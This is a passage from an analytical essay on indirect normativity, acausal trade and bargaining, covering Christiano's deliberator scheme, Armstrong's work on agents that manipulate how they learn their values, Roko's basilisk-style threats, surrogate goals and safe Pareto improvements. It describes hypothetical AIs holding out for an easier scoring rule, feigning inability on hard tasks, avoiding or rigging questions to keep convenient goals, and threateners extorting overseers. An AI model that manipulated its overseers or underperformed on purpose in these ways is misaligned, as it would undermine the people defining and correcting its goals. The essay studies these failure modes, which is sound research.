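Christiano also wanted the deliberators to consider the AI's behaviour, because that is how they control it in detail. Never considering it would prevent the AI from influencing U, but would also leave U unable to guide the AI.

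The participant who had replied suggested a compromise in which the AI should control how much utility it gets, as any agent with a goal does, but not the researchers who define that utility. The deliberators could first settle on a rule for scoring the AI's conduct, without studying the AI, and only then apply the rule. Someone else thought this was only a sensible precaution, which the deliberators might modify or drop once they understood enough theory to reason about the AI safely.

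### What an AI could gain by holding out

Suppose the deliberators choose one of two rules for the outer AI to apply to the real world. The full rule measures how well people's lives go. The easy rule gives a high score for keeping people alive and fed. A helpful AI does its best under either rule. A stubborn AI follows the easy rule if it concludes that the deliberators chose it, and otherwise does almost nothing. The table gives invented values, out of 100, for U and for how good the resulting world is for people.

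| | Full rule | Easy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI | U = 0.6, world worth 60 | U = 0.9, world worth 25 |
| Stubborn AI | U = 0.1, world worth 10 | U = 0.9, world worth 25 |

Deliberators who ignore the AI choose the full rule on its merits. The AI then gets 0.6 by helping and 0.1 by being stubborn, so both a causal and an updateless AI will help.

Now suppose the deliberators predict the AI's policy first and concede if they expect it to be stubborn. Conceding looks sensible to them, because a world worth 25 is better than one worth 10. A causal AI treats the rule as already settled. If it gives probability p to the full rule, it expects

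- 0.6p + 0.9(1 − p) from helping, and
- 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) from being stubborn.

Helping is better by 0.5p, so the causal AI helps, the deliberators foresee this, and people get the world worth 60. An updateless AI compares whole policies, including their effect on the prediction, as it would in Newcomb's problem. If the prediction is perfect, a policy of helping leads to the full rule and gives the AI 0.6, while stubbornness leads to the easy rule and gives it 0.9. The AI therefore chooses stubbornness, and people get the world worth 25.

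Stubbornness can be the better policy even if the deliberators' prediction is imperfect. If they are right with probability q, the stubborn policy is worth 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) and the helpful policy is worth 0.6q + 0.9(1 − q), so stubbornness is better when q is above about 0.73. Deliberators with an unlimited computer should predict far more accurately than that, which makes them easier to exploit.

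Uncertainty about whether the deliberators would concede gives more protection. If they predict perfectly but the AI gives only probability c to their conceding, stubbornness is worth 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c). This exceeds 0.6 only if c is above 0.625. A reputation for firmness would therefore keep the AI helpful, provided that the AI could work out that the reputation was accurate.

Building a causal AI would work in this example only because the deliberators give the AI a rule to apply. In Christiano's definition, the deliberators apply the rule themselves and return only a number. An updateless AI would treat the two arrangements in much the same way, but the number could not guide a causal AI at all.

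### Which dependence the attack needs

Let r be the scoring rule, a the AI's conduct and V_r(a) the score that the rule gives to that conduct, so that

U = V_r(a).

The deliberators can steer the AI with a fixed rule *r*, as long as the score varies with *a*, but the attack works only if *r* itself varies with the AI's policy. The AI must also have a decision theory that takes this dependence into account and know enough about the deliberators to predict which policies would make them choose an easier rule. Similarly, a teacher can give different essays different marks under one marking scheme, but a pupil gains by refusing to write only if the teacher would change the scheme in response.

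Deliberators could therefore study the AI as closely as they liked while scoring it, provided that nothing they learned affected the rule r. In practice, they would want r to depend on what the AI is able to do, but not on what it is willing to do. If they hope that the AI will replace itself with a better agent, they need to know what sort of replacement it can build, and a rule that it cannot understand will guide it badly. An AI might exploit this by adopting a policy of failing at difficult tasks, so that its unwillingness looked like inability. Unlimited simulations might expose the pretence, but the deliberators would have to tell unwillingness from inability in an unfamiliar mind whose behaviour depends on how it expects them to judge it.

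### A trade between two worlds

Wei Dai interpreted Christiano's scheme as a trade in which the AI improves our world and the deliberators return a high number. He connected it with his earlier idea of an "Instrumentally Friendly AI", which does not share human values but has reason to serve them. Earlier discussions of trade between AIs in different possible worlds had assumed that an AI without human values would devote at best a small share of any world it controlled to them. Wei Dai asked whether designers could get almost the whole universe for human values by carefully choosing the AI's decision procedure and utility function.

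Christiano's AI is a promising candidate because neither side loses anything by the trade. The AI gives up nothing it values by using our entire world for our benefit, and the deliberators can return 1, the highest possible number, as easily as 0.

In the example above, the AI gained by holding out for the easy rule because the deliberators gave its best work only 0.6. If they had judged that work by what was achievable and given it 0.95, holding out for the easy rule, which is worth 0.9, would have lost the AI 0.05. Generous scoring therefore removes much of the incentive to hold out, although an AI that doubts its own abilities may still prefer the easy rule. If it expects to earn the 0.95 with probability 0.8 and otherwise get nothing, the full rule is worth only 0.76 to it, less than the 0.9 from the easy rule.

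Either side could bargain badly. Deliberators who are too eager for a deal might accept a world far worse than the AI could have provided. If they demand something the AI thinks impossible, all its options score about equally badly, so the scores no longer help it choose. An AI that wrongly expects the deliberators to give way may hold out against people who never do. That produces the worst result in the table for both sides, with U at 0.1 and a world worth 10. An AI that gives way too easily would suit its builders, unless it also gave way to outsiders.

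Each side must also believe that the other will keep the bargain. By the time H returns the number, nothing H does can physically change our world. If H reasons causally, H may therefore see no point in rewarding the AI, and an AI that predicts this has no reason to earn the reward. H could keep the bargain out of honesty or because H takes acausal influence into account, but the AI must be confident that H will.

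The example shows that knowing more than the other side can be a disadvantage. The deliberators can study the AI for as long as they like, while it must guess about them from limited evidence. But each side gains when the other adapts to its policy. Extra computing power helps the deliberators predict what the AI will do, but does not by itself make them refuse to adapt to it.

### Inviting other superintelligences to choose

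*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes deliberately making an AI's behaviour depend on superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, or in other universes, by giving it a goal that would make it follow their lead. Bostrom regarded this as a second-best option in case nobody can work out in time how to implement coherent extrapolated volition. A Hail Mary is a long, desperate pass in American football, and the hope here is that some of the distant superintelligences have values close enough to ours for the plan to work.

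In the original version, the AI would copy the physical structures that it believes alien superintelligences would build. This requires a measure of similarity that matches human judgement, because by a crude physical measure a large person may be more like a cylinder of the same size and mass than like a small person. In another version, the AI would consider what program an alien superintelligence would tell it to run if the superintelligence received a message describing our AI's situation. This is indirect normativity with alien AIs as the deliberators. They might choose a program that carries out the extrapolated volition of the civilisation that built them, or one that carries out their own wishes.

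The version with porous values relies on acausal trade. A porous value covers a vast region but leaves plenty of room for other values. For example, our AI might want other superintelligences to build a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Each file would take almost no resources to make, but our AI could not make files on behalf of distant AIs, so it would offer them some influence over its actions in exchange for making them. The distant AIs would know nothing about the individual people on Earth, but those that wished us well could use this influence to have our AI help its neighbours.

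Designers could combine this with their main attempt at a good utility function, U1. If U2 is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, Bostrom suggests that, where U1 is not negative, the AI should maximise

U = U1(1 + γU2) + εU2.

The weight γ sets the importance of the cookies, and ε is a tiny number that makes the AI value them even if U1 is zero. Suppose the main attempt goes wrong and U1 ends up counting paperclips, the AI controls 10^11 galaxies, and γ is 0.1. If U2 rises from 0 to 1 per cent, U rises by about 0.1 per cent, so the AI should be willing to give up about 10^8 galaxies for that increase. (Bostrom gives 10^9, ten times what his formula implies.) If the alien AIs capture only 1 per cent of that, 1 per cent of them care about people at all, and those values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group, people would still get 100 galaxies, far more than they would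 get from an AI interested only in paperclips.

How U2 is defined affects how other agents behave. If U2 were the fraction of all regions of space that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 contained a superintelligence, no trade could raise U2 by more than 10^−200, so our AI would ignore it. Using the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie avoids this, but it gives each of them a reason to copy itself many times to gain more votes. The competition could waste as many resources as the influence is worth. Bostrom therefore suggests counting only superintelligences that arose independently. They would still gain by preventing rivals from arising, and our AI could raise the fraction by preventing AIs that would build no cookies from arising. He considers excluding any AI that ours could have causally affected.

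Trade may also fail if so many AIs want the same kind of cookie that alien AIs will build it to trade with the others anyway, because our AI can then benefit from the cookies without giving anything in return. Bostrom suggests counting a cookie only if its maker built it specifically to trade with our AI. This requires defining what the maker would have done if our AI had wanted something else.

Designers also cannot easily reserve the influence for friendly traders. They might define the cookie as a data file of the human genome, so that only AIs from human-like civilisations would know what to build. But a small universe probably contains no other civilisation with our DNA. A universe large enough to contain one would also contain many other civilisations whose AIs want their makers' genomes, so many that almost any genome would satisfy some AI. Traders from anywhere could then build genomes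 at random and still find AIs to trade with.

Bostrom argues that mixing in values that are at worst neutral risks only diluting the good outcome. The cookies are certainly harmless, but what our AI gives in exchange for them may not be, because it would be giving influence to superintelligences whose aims nobody on Earth has examined. Some of these superintelligences might want things done here that people would find horrifying. The proposal is more attractive as insurance against a worthless future than as an addition to a goal that already works.

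### Choosing what to learn

An AI that learns its goal while acting can also influence that goal by ordinary physical means. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this problem motivated value selection. An agent already has some values while it is learning new ones from people. Its existing values give it a reason to avoid certain questions, phrase others misleadingly, or choose the person most likely to give a convenient answer.

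His example is an agent that is unsure whether its purpose is to bake cakes or to kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask, and will then value only what it is told to value. If it judges its later actions by its present, divided values, asking is worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to know. A simple fix is to judge each future action by the values the agent will have when it acts. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

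A subtler problem remains. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, because it would bake a single cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay evenly divided until somebody actually tells it the answer. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. If C(u) is the claim that the utility function u is the correct one, then for every possible action a,

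expected value of P(C(u)) after doing a = P(C(u)) now.

An agent that obeys this rule and knows that it will hear "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. It can still learn, since an answer may move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but it must expect the increases and decreases to cancel out.

Even this rule is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of one product or one of the other, but doesn't know which is easier. If it expects to hear "the moral option is the hard one", it will again avoid asking, because asking would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1. The agent still satisfies the rule, since cake and death each keep an overall probability of one half. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He is unsure how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and concedes that it may be too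 strict to be useful.

He also offers a more direct method that makes an agent indifferent to a change of goal. When the goal changes from u to v, the agent's score becomes v, minus what it could expect from v, plus what it would have expected from u if the change had failed. Suppose it expects 4 from its old goal. If it expects 9 from an easy new goal, its expected score is 9 − 9 + 4 = 4, and if it expects 2 from a difficult one, its expected score is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. It therefore gains nothing by seeking an easy goal. But it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values, and it may have no reason to maintain the machinery for changing its goal.

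This method removes the reward for manipulation rather than blocking the means, so in principle it might also discourage acausal manipulation. But there is no obvious place to apply it in Christiano's AI, which pursues U from the start and never switches goals.

### Riggable and unriggable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later generalised these ideas. It studied agents that learn a reward function, which serves as the utility function here, while also trying to maximise it, and it distinguished two requirements.

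- A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the correct reward function, so that the agent can only discover it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask recommends. Banking will bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, with an even chance of either answer, asking only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the parents choose independently, each with an even chance of either answer, the process is unriggable because the child can't shift the average result by choosing whom to ask. But the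 child can still influence it, because that choice decides their career whenever the parents disagree.

If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father, although someone who wanted to be a banker, or a doctor, would see the lost reward as pure waste. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it might learn.

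Preventing rigging doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it aims for its own side to lose, but it can't influence which side it will play. The chance that its goal will be for white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

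The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent that learned by asking avoided them. Banking therefore remained half of its goal, and it took the money, scoring 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the correct reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9 under the correct function.

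That second agent used a counterfactual. An AI told to maximise whatever reward a person writes in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. An AI told to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by writing the message, because its own message is no evidence of what the person would have written. This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but designers must settle many details in advance, including what counts as writing or asking. If people can revise the process while the AI is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so letting them correct mistakes also gives the AI a way to manipulate the process.

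### Influence without a causal path

Christiano's U appears to fully satisfy the stricter of these requirements, because a causal diagram would have no arrow from the AI's policy to U. But the updateless AI in the earlier example obtained an easier rule without any such arrow.

The definitions don't cover this case because they assign probabilities to environments without considering the agent's policy. They assume that the agent's actions affect what it observes, but not which environment it is in. That assumption fails if the environment contains somebody who has predicted the policy. Suppose the deliberators concede to stubborn AIs and predict correctly 90 per cent of the time. The easy rule then has a probability of 0.9 if the AI's policy is to be stubborn and 0.1 if its policy is to help. A causal AI would use the same probability in both cases, say 0.5, and would find nothing to rig.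 An updateless AI would use 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the process riggable.

This problem also arises outside learning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment. An agent that others can predict is not separate, because part of its environment already reflects its reasoning. Bostrom's last filter has the same weakness. It would exclude every AI that ours could causally affect, but not those that respond to a prediction of it, and his scheme needs such AIs as trading partners.

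The counterfactual envelope doesn't solve the problem either. A writer who has read the AI's design and expects it to resist difficult instructions may write an easy one. This could happen even in the imagined case where nobody switches the AI on, because the writer still intends the instruction for an AI that is running.

Some of the conditions can be read more broadly. Armstrong's equation refers to what an agent should expect after doing a, and he sets aside the philosophical question of what such conditionals mean. Arbital's essay on indirect decision theory also leaves open how to interpret the "do(a)" in its formula for expected utility. If "doing a" includes everything that depends on the AI's policy, conservation of expected ethics would also forbid acausal manipulation of the rule. But meeting the condition would then depend as much on the deliberators as on the AI. Engineers could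 not ensure it by adjusting how the AI learns, because it would fail whenever the deliberators were willing to concede.

Engineers might instead try to build an AI that considers how the deliberators will score its conduct but ignores any effect its policy has on their choice of rule. Christiano's definition makes this hard because the AI's only goal is a single number that reflects both the scoring and the choice of rule. Updateless decision theory does not separate the two either, because both depend on the AI's policy.

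## How outsiders can threaten the deliberators

An agent outside Christiano's scheme can also try to influence the number the deliberators return, by threatening to do something terrible unless they return the one it wants. In 2013 somebody posted *an argument against indirect normativity* on LessWrong, calling the argument X and saying that Christiano had agreed it was serious when he heard it. The author gave no details of X because it drew on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had banned from discussion. The author thought readers who understood both the basilisk and Christiano's proposal would need about five minutes to work X out, since there was only one obvious way to combine them.

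Several readers believed they had found the argument. One had thought of it while reading Christiano's original post and assumed Christiano already knew about it. Another agreed that X was a weakness of the approach, along with some related problems that had nothing to do with basilisks. A third found a version of the argument but considered it too speculative to be the proposal's biggest problem. They discussed it mostly in private messages, so they may not all have had the same argument in mind.

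### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't do everything they could to help create it. He thought even a benevolent AI might do this, because fear of punishment would make people give more money to preventing global disasters. Roko meant this as an objection to building an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

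The LessWrong wiki's page *Roko's basilisk* explains the mechanism with two agents, one living before the other. The later agent's program does things the earlier agent likes if the earlier agent left it a large sum of money, and things the earlier agent dislikes otherwise. If the earlier agent knows this program exactly and is certain that it will run one day, the threat can work before the later agent exists. A later agent that follows causal decision theory cannot make such a threat, because by the time it exists, the earlier agent has either left the money or not, and punishment would change nothing. An updateless agent might still punish, because its policy also affects anyone who predicts it.

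Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument, though *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says outside accounts often omit this. In 2014, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for rejecting it. The first was that an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources on punishment, although he admitted that decision theories like his own weaken this objection because they allow agents to keep costly promises. The second was that people know far too little about any future AI. The AI would do best if people believed it would punish them but it never had to, and they could rule out such a bluff only if they knew a great deal about how the AI reasons. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they were trying to arrange it.

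### A reconstruction of X

This reconstruction of X, which the post never states, puts H in the place of Roko's human reader. With T, the deliberators could run a threatener's program to the end and see whether it punishes people who refuse. The ignorance that Yudkowsky thought protects people today might therefore not protect the deliberators.

The threatener could be an AI in a world that the deliberators simulate or only reason about. It can't reach them, but it can make people in its own world suffer, perhaps including copies of H, and a decent H would care about that. The threatener demands that the deliberators return a high number only if the outer AI serves it. If the outer AI predicts that they will obey, it starts serving the threatener at once.

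The argument has five premises:

1. The deliberators can model the threatener well enough to know what it will do if they refuse.
2. The threatener can predict how they will respond.
3. The threatener can commit itself to punishing a refusal.
4. The deliberators would give in.
5. The number they return steers a powerful AI.

One reply in the thread conceded that the problem would go away if the simulated researchers who define the AI's goal could resist all blackmail. This fits the reconstruction but does not prove that the author had exactly these steps in mind.

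### Could a threat reach them?

If Christiano's design works at all, the number steers a powerful AI, so H is an unusually valuable target. A threatener could gain control of our world from H, compared with only a lifetime's savings from Roko's reader.

T gives the deliberators the means to model a threatener, but they might choose not to. In 2010 Yudkowsky told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive. Designers could try to build the same caution into the defining process. But H would have to know which thoughts to avoid, and deliberators who search simulated worlds for colleagues might come across a threatener.

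The deliberators might also find many threateners with conflicting demands. If one wants the universe full of paperclips and another wants it full of gold obelisks, obeying one means defying the other. People who have no idea which threats are more common have no reason to obey any of them. This ignorance probably protects us better than it would protect the deliberators, who could use T to work out which threateners are most common and what they want.

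A threatener might be able to predict the deliberators. Christiano's scheme requires the outer AI to work out roughly what they would conclude, using an ordinary, finite computer. If the outer AI can do this, another powerful AI might be able to do it too. But predicting how a decent person will respond to a particular threat after a thousand years of thought is much harder than predicting that they will condemn torture. A threatener in another universe would also have to find out who the volunteer was, while one in our own future might have a copy of the record.

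Commitment is harder to explain, because punishing a refusal only leaves the threatener worse off. An updateless threatener might punish anyway. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might also rewrite its own goals to become better at making and resisting threats, provided that others can at least partly observe those goals. An AI that had made itself value punishing people who refuse would punish them willingly.

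T makes this kind of commitment more effective because the deliberators could read the threatener's code and confirm that it would carry out the threat. They could also detect a bluff, so bluffing would be pointless and only genuine threats would remain. People who couldn't check would have some reason to ignore bluffs and genuine threats alike. Knowing more about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage in bargaining, as with the outer AI's attempts to get an easy goal.

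The remaining premise is that the deliberators would give in. It matters most because the other agent has reason to threaten them only if it expects them to give in.

### A threat game

Suppose the threatener gains 5 if the deliberators obey and loses 1 if it has to punish them. These payoffs and the deliberators' losses in the table are invented.

| | Threatener | Deliberators |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
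| Threat, and they obey | 5 | −5 |
| Threat, and they refuse and suffer the punishment | −1 | −10 |

If the threatener thinks they will obey with probability p, making the threat is worth

5p − 1 × (1 − p) = 6p − 1.

The threat therefore pays only if p is greater than 1/6.

Deliberators who wait for a threat before deciding will obey, because obeying loses them 5 and refusing loses them 10. The threatener foresees this and makes the threat. Updateless deliberators compare whole policies instead. If the threatener predicts them perfectly, it never threatens those whose policy is always to refuse, so they lose nothing. They must be willing to lose 10 if a threat came, but that willingness prevents the threat. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

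In this example, the deliberators could obey up to one time in six without making threats worthwhile. More generally, if the threatener gains G from obedience and loses k by carrying out the punishment, a threat is worthwhile when the probability of obedience, p, exceeds k/(G + k). With k = 1, raising G from 5 to 5,000 lowers this limit from 1/6 to 1/5,001. An agent that hopes to control the outer AI has an enormous amount to gain, so even a tiny chance that the deliberators will give in may be enough to tempt it.

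### When refusal fails

The threatener may wrongly predict whether the deliberators will obey. Suppose it makes a threat whenever it expects obedience, and its predictions are wrong with probability e. Deliberators who always refuse then lose an average of 10e, and those who always obey lose an average of 5(1 − e). Refusing is better as long as e is below 1/3. With an error rate of 10 per cent, those who refuse lose an average of 1 and those who obey lose 4.5. At 40 per cent, the average losses are 4 for refusing and 3 for obeying.

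A sensible threatener would also take its own errors into account. If it knows that only 2 per cent of such groups obey, and its predictions are 90 per cent reliable, then even a group that it expects to obey will actually do so with probability

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.155.

That probability is just under 1/6, so it threatens nobody. If 5 per cent of groups obey, the probability rises to 0.32, and it threatens every group that it expects to obey, including some that will refuse. Groups that refuse therefore help protect each other, but only if nearly all groups refuse.

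A more difficult opponent binds itself to punish refusal before predicting anything. The deliberators' policy can't deter this opponent, which decided without considering it. If they refuse, they will suffer the punishment, but if they make an exception for such opponents, every threatener will have a reason to become one. Suppose they face one threatener that has bound itself in this way with probability s, and that otherwise makes only threats it would benefit from. Their expected loss is 10s if they always refuse and 5 if they always obey, so refusing is better only if s is less than one half.

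Finally, the threatener may lose almost nothing by carrying out the punishment. If k is 0, any chance of obedience makes the threat worthwhile, and the threatener has no reason to hold back even if refusal is certain. A civilisation with vast spare computing power might come close to this. An agent that enjoys cruelty, however, would hurt people whatever the deliberators did, so it is not making a threat as defined here, and no policy of refusal will stop it.

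H might also be unable to keep to the policy. H would have to refuse while believing that real people would suffer as a result, which would be harder for a more compassionate volunteer. One commenter on the 2013 post wondered whether X was about people who aren't smart enough to follow something like UDT, but intelligence may not be the main difficulty. The deliberators could write a program that ignores threats, chooses the number by a fixed rule, and returns it without their involvement. They would still have to resist changing the program before they ran it.

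### What the thread replied

The commenter who warned of blackmail thought it endangered any AI whose decision theory takes acausal influence into account, and also causal AIs that meet agents capable of credible commitments. On this view, designers who specified an AI's values directly would face the same danger. Another commenter disagreed and thought that the basilisk, if it worked, would doom every indirect approach but not a direct one, though the direct approach had its own, probably insurmountable, problems.

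A blackmailer could extract resources from an AI with a written list of values, but the AI would keep those values and could look for a way to stop handing resources over. If the deliberators under indirect normativity give in, they change the utility function itself. The outer AI then has no reason to resist, because its goal is to serve the threatener. Indirect normativity also gives blackmailers people to threaten, in addition to the AI. Engineers can test how an AI responds to threats before they release it, but they can't test how H would respond.

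Another participant, who had a similar proposal involving simulated researchers, doubted that blackmail differs from ordinary bargaining. The feeling of being blackmailed might just be the feeling of bargaining badly against a strong opponent. If so, the remedy is to learn to bargain well and avoid strong opponents until then. This is a problem for any plan that has the deliberators accept every fair trade and refuse every threat, because it requires telling the two apart.

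The definition of a threat used here requires the threatener to give something up to punish the target, but that doesn't fully separate threats from ordinary bargaining, since a seller who walks away from a reasonable offer also gives up a profit. A better test may be whether the target would be worse off than if the other party had never existed. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, relies on something like this. He proposes that a successful future civilisation should simulate young AIs that have just taken over a world, and give 10 planets to each one that leaves its humans alive and free. If an AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, sparing its humans loses it one planet if it is in the real world and gains it 10 if it is simulated, so the deal is worthwhile if the probability of being simulated is more than 1/11.

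Matolcsi argues that this is an offer, because an AI that refuses can still get a server to run on and, by the standards of most goals, is better off than if nobody had run the simulations. He opposes threatening simulated AIs with torture, partly on moral grounds and partly because a smart AI might ignore threats. The deliberators could apply the same test to outsiders who want influence over the outer AI. They could trade with an outsider that offers to help people in its world and ignore one that threatens to hurt them. But an outsider could make hurting people its normal practice and then offer to stop in exchange for influence. To detect this, the deliberators would have to work out how the outsider would have behaved if there had been nobody to influence, and the answer depends on how far back they imagine the change.

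The same participant had another answer, probably the strongest in the thread: "Whatever problem you can notice now, they could also notice". The researchers inside the definition could refuse to bargain until they were ready, and only an unsolvable flaw would be fatal to the goal. T supports this argument, because nobody outside can set the deliberators a deadline. However, the threatener acts on a prediction of their final answer, so it doesn't need to catch them unprepared. Waiting helps only if they eventually become people who refuse and the threatener can tell that they will. H also has to get through the early years without making a promise in a panic.

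The participant was more worried that designers might give the outer AI the wrong decision theory. It could then lose a bargaining game itself and effectively stop trying to work out its goal.

### The search for an equilibrium without blackmail

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that an obvious equilibrium exists in which agents make every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. The 2013 commenter said that workshops at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were trying to derive a robust version. According to *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has formally defined one. Nobody has formally shown that an updateless agent would give in to blackmail, either.

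One reason for the difficulty is that the threat game has two equilibria. In one, the deliberators always refuse and the threatener never threatens. In the other, the threatener always threatens and punishes refusal, and the deliberators always obey. In this second equilibrium, the deliberators would lose 10 instead of 5 by refusing, and the threatener would lose 5 by backing down. Neither side can tell from the rule "follow the best policy" which equilibrium it is in. Each would like to commit to its own policy first and leave the other to adapt.

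This can lead to a commitment race, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before they have thought carefully. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs, gives an example. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60 per cent of it. Both may lock in the demand before either can verify what the other has done, and then neither can retreat from a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid. The group's earlier agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable.

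Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments will have such races. Suppose he and another agent must agree how to share $10 or get nothing, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other agent commits to demanding $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is worth slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 to the other agent, so it would have done at least as well by asking for $5, and committing early doesn't help. If it demands $9, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9. The corresponding rule in the threat game is to obey slightly less than one time in six.

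Under this rule, agents give up some good deals to make greed unprofitable. Even if the other agent sincerely believes that $6 is its fair share, the two end up with nothing about one time in six. The rule also requires each side to have some idea of what is fair. That may be easy when somebody is demanding payment for not torturing people, but it is much harder when two civilisations with different values are dividing a universe. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful without settling who should get what.

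### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to direct threats at something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner who lets an AI make decisions for him. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the business leaves the local market. The owner can instruct his AI to care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs it the same and is just as likely to work. If the AI refuses and the competitor burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

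Suppose the deliberators in the threat game obey with probability 0.3. The threatener expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 from an ordinary threat, and the deliberators expect to lose 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5. If the threatener instead makes a surrogate threat, and would lose the same amount by carrying it out, it still expects to gain 0.8, but the deliberators expect to lose only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

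Since the threatener expects the same from both threats, it has no reason to choose the harmless one. To give it one, the deliberators could make themselves slightly less likely to obey ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this has a downside if a threatener is too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal, because the agent's response to its ordinary threats will have changed without any benefit. They still see an advantage over a commitment never to give in, because a surrogate goal does not harm the threatener. It also doesn't require anyone to work out how strong each side's bargaining position is.

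The threatener must also believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same, and compared four methods:

- instructions in the prompt that explained surrogate goals;
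- fine-tuning, which trained the model further on surrogate threats paired with its responses to the matching ordinary threats;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation in a separate conversation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step procedure matched the responses about equally well, and much better than the prompt alone. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects in other situations, because the model answers a question normally if it detects no surrogate threat. The researchers used separate conversations partly because a model might be less likely to give in if the conversation revealed that the threat was harmless.

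These results come from short written scenarios in which the agent could only give in or refuse, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. They show that developers can make an AI respond similarly to the two kinds of threat, but not that a powerful opponent would find the similarity convincing.

H would find it harder than a language model would to adopt a surrogate goal. H can't just decide to care about a burnt banknote as much as about a tortured child, and will always know which of the two is harmless. A threatener that predicts H well will know this too and will prefer the ordinary threat. H could build an AI inside T, give it the surrogate goal and let it choose the number, but H would then be trusting that AI with the whole future, and the deliberators already face the danger of a hostile AI inside T.

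### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have bargained without it, so they can agree to it even if they disagree about who would have won. In another example, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting one.

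Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and disaster follows if both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so nobody expects a concession. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and commit in advance to actions and payments that depend on what they write. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

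| Choices | Original game | Game on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first pays 3 of the resulting 8, which gives 5 and 3. The unused option makes this possible, because it produces a larger total than any of the outcomes they would normally reach. If both write "dare", they choose at random between both daring, with probability 5/12, and both swerving, with probability 7/12. Each then expects

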